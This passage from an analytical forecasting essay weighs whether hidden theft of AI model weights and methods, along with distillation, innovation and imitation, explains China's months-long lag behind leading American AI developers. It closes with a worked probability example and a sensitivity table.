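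Computing power limits how far stolen methods can take a developer. Effective computing power is growing fifteenfold a year, so a developer with all the leader's methods but only a fifth of its chips would trail by log 5 ÷ log 15 of a year, or about seven months, which is as long as the entire present lead. With a tenth of the chips, it would trail by ten months. This estimate is crude because it treats effective computing power as the only thing that determines capability, but it suggests that a company short of chips would not close the gap however many methods it stole.

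Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. Mythos Preview is rumoured to have about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. China's chips are also less suited to running very large models. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B200 could read data from memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, although Chinese chips had been improving faster on this measure. A thief might use the stolen model to answer a few important questions long before it could run thousands of copies for research or sell the model to the public.

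### Why the lag has stayed so steady

Chinese models stay a few months behind, but this lag alone is not good evidence of hidden theft, because there are at least four other explanations for it.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, credits distillation for how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Copying outputs would produce this kind of lag, because a developer can't copy a model before its release and then needs a few months to collect the answers and train on them. The timing also fits to some extent, since scaling01 found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, although American companies had more chips and better models to help them.

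Others doubt that distillation can do so much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post written at the American AI company Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. It attributes the larger gains to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. It also argues that Chinese companies could pay domestic experts to write the data instead, though this would be more expensive and more trouble, so losing access to American models would slow them down but not stop them.

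Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, listed several causes in testimony to the Senate in 2026, including real innovation in China. Qi attributes DeepSeek's rise to better algorithms, model designs and efficiency, with far less computing power than American companies had. Innovation can also explain a steady lag. If Chinese developers have a constant fraction of American computing power and their methods improve as fast as American ones, they will stay a constant number of months behind.

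Following is also easier than leading. Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer with little computing power to keep up: improving its own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, replicating their innovations, and training on the outputs of their models. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. Replication doesn't require spying, since companies publish some of their methods, employees change jobs, and a successful product proves that an approach works. No Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index, which is what we would expect if much of China's progress came from following.

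Finally, some of the apparent catching up comes from how it is measured. scaling01 suggests that the skills in the Artificial Analysis index are easy to train for, and CAISI's results on private tests support this. scaling01 also suggests that the fastest Chinese companies may look impressive partly because analysts pick out the fastest ones.

Hidden theft could produce the same pattern as any of these. SCSP concludes that benchmark data alone cannot separate Chinese progress from gains due to distillation. Gains from espionage are even harder to separate, because espionage leaves no exchanges to count. Research budgets might offer a test, since a company that learns from the leaders, legally or not, should spend less on experiments and more on final training runs. Epoch found that MiniMax's budget fitted this prediction and Z.ai's did not, which is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

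The known causes are probably enough to explain the seven-month lag without any undiscovered espionage. This doesn't make hidden theft unlikely, because theft could have replaced some homegrown progress. But a forecaster who already accounts for distillation, innovation and imitation shouldn't raise the probability of theft much because of the lag.

A change in the lag would be more informative. If the lag grew soon after American companies blocked a source of copying, that would be decent evidence that the source had mattered. Qi thinks the United States has pulled ahead again since mid-2026, and suggests this is because American companies are making their models harder to copy and using AI to improve AI. Both changes are happening at once, so their effects are hard to separate, and the October revision of the index makes it hard to judge how much the lag has grown.

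### Stolen weights in AI 2027 and later forecasts

Dean's supplement to the AI 2027 scenario avoids some of these difficulties by measuring China's six-month lag against the best internal American models. That lag presumably already reflects the staff leaks that Dean assumes, so adding the theft of weights in early 2027 does not count those leaks twice.

The stolen model in AI 2027 is valuable mainly because it already speeds up its owner's research. The theft therefore gives China a product that will be out of date in six months, but it can also speed up China's own research. How much it does so depends on chips, because the model needs to run in many copies and test its ideas on additional hardware.

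A scenario has to follow one course of events, so it contains one theft on one date, but a forecast should spread its probability over thefts that may or may not have happened. If the government took 122 days to notice a theft (Mandiant's median for espionage) instead of Dean's one month, the thief would have three more months of undisturbed use, or half of the six-month lead.

Later forecasts often extend trend lines instead. scaling01's projection that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in December 2026 does not account for theft separately, but extending the trend means assuming that whatever produced it will continue, including distillation and any leaks. The projection would be too optimistic about China if American security improved, and too pessimistic if a Chinese company obtained an entire model. The division proposed by tilmanr and Schaeffer is better suited to such scenarios because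 a forecaster can change one component without changing the others. They single out distillation as plausibly important and relatively easy to fix.

### A worked forecast

The example at the start uses a measured lead of seven months, a 25% chance of a theft whose benefits have not yet appeared, and a four-month gain from that theft. Four months is slightly more than the value of one good training method, or the average value of stolen weights over their useful life.

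The earlier calculation gave a 25% chance of at least one hidden theft of leading weights in the past four years, at a rate of one theft every ten years. But a model stolen three years ago is worthless today. If only the past seven months count, the same rate gives a chance of about 5%, and reaching 25% would take roughly one theft every two years. Stolen methods stay useful for longer and probably leak more often, so 25% is a reasonable illustration for weights and methods together, but nobody has enough data to estimate the actual chance.

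With these inputs, there is a 75% chance that the lead is seven months and a 25% chance that it is three. The mean is six months, although the lead is not six months in either case. Suppose a government is considering a safety plan that works only if the lead is at least six months. The plan has a 75% chance of succeeding with a month to spare and a 25% chance of falling three months short, but a government that looked only at the mean would expect it to just succeed. A plan that needs only two months succeeds in both cases, so the possibility of theft shouldn't affect that decision.

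The split also lets a forecaster update on news, which a single estimate of six months would not. Suppose the next Chinese flagship model would have a 60% chance of coming within four months of the best American model if a theft had occurred, and a 15% chance otherwise. If it does come that close, the probability of theft rises from 25% to 57%, and the mean lead falls to 4.7 months. If it doesn't, the probability of theft falls to 14%.

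The next table changes one input at a time.

| Case | Lead without theft | Lead with theft | Chance of theft | Mean lead | Chance that the lead is under six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 7 | 3 | 25% | 6.0 | 25% |
| Theft less likely | 7 | 3 | 10% | 6.6 | 10% |
| Theft more likely | 7 | 3 | 50% | 5.0 | 50% |
| Gain of one month | 7 | 6 | 25% | 6.75 | 0% |
| Gain of seven months | 7 | 0 | 25% | 5.25 | 25% |
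| Measured lead of four months | 4 | 0 | 25% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Measured lead of ten months | 10 | 6 | 25% | 9.0 | 0% |

The measured lead affects the mean most, and published estimates of it differ by several months. Estimates for Kimi K3 alone range from just over one month to more than five, a spread about as large as the whole gain from theft in this example. Measuring the lead better would therefore help a forecaster at least as much as a better guess about espionage.

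The measured lead is also uncertain. If it is equally likely to be five, seven or nine months, the chance that the true lead is under six months is 33% without any theft. Including the 25% chance of a four-month gain from theft raises that to 50%, because a theft would cut even a nine-month lead to five months.

The effect of a hidden theft also depends on the date of the forecast. If the thief took weights, the three-month lead drifts back towards seven over the following months, so a forecast for the summer of 2027 should largely discount a model copied in the autumn of 2026 and allow instead for thefts in between. The effect of stolen methods fades more slowly, and they should count for more in a forecast for next year than in one for next week, because the thief will probably not have finished training a model with them by then.

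Estimates of the AI lead need an allowance for hidden theft even if analysts wait for news of thefts. Half of the modern thefts described earlier took two years or more to become public. By then a stolen model will usually no longer affect the current lead, and a newer theft may still be hidden.
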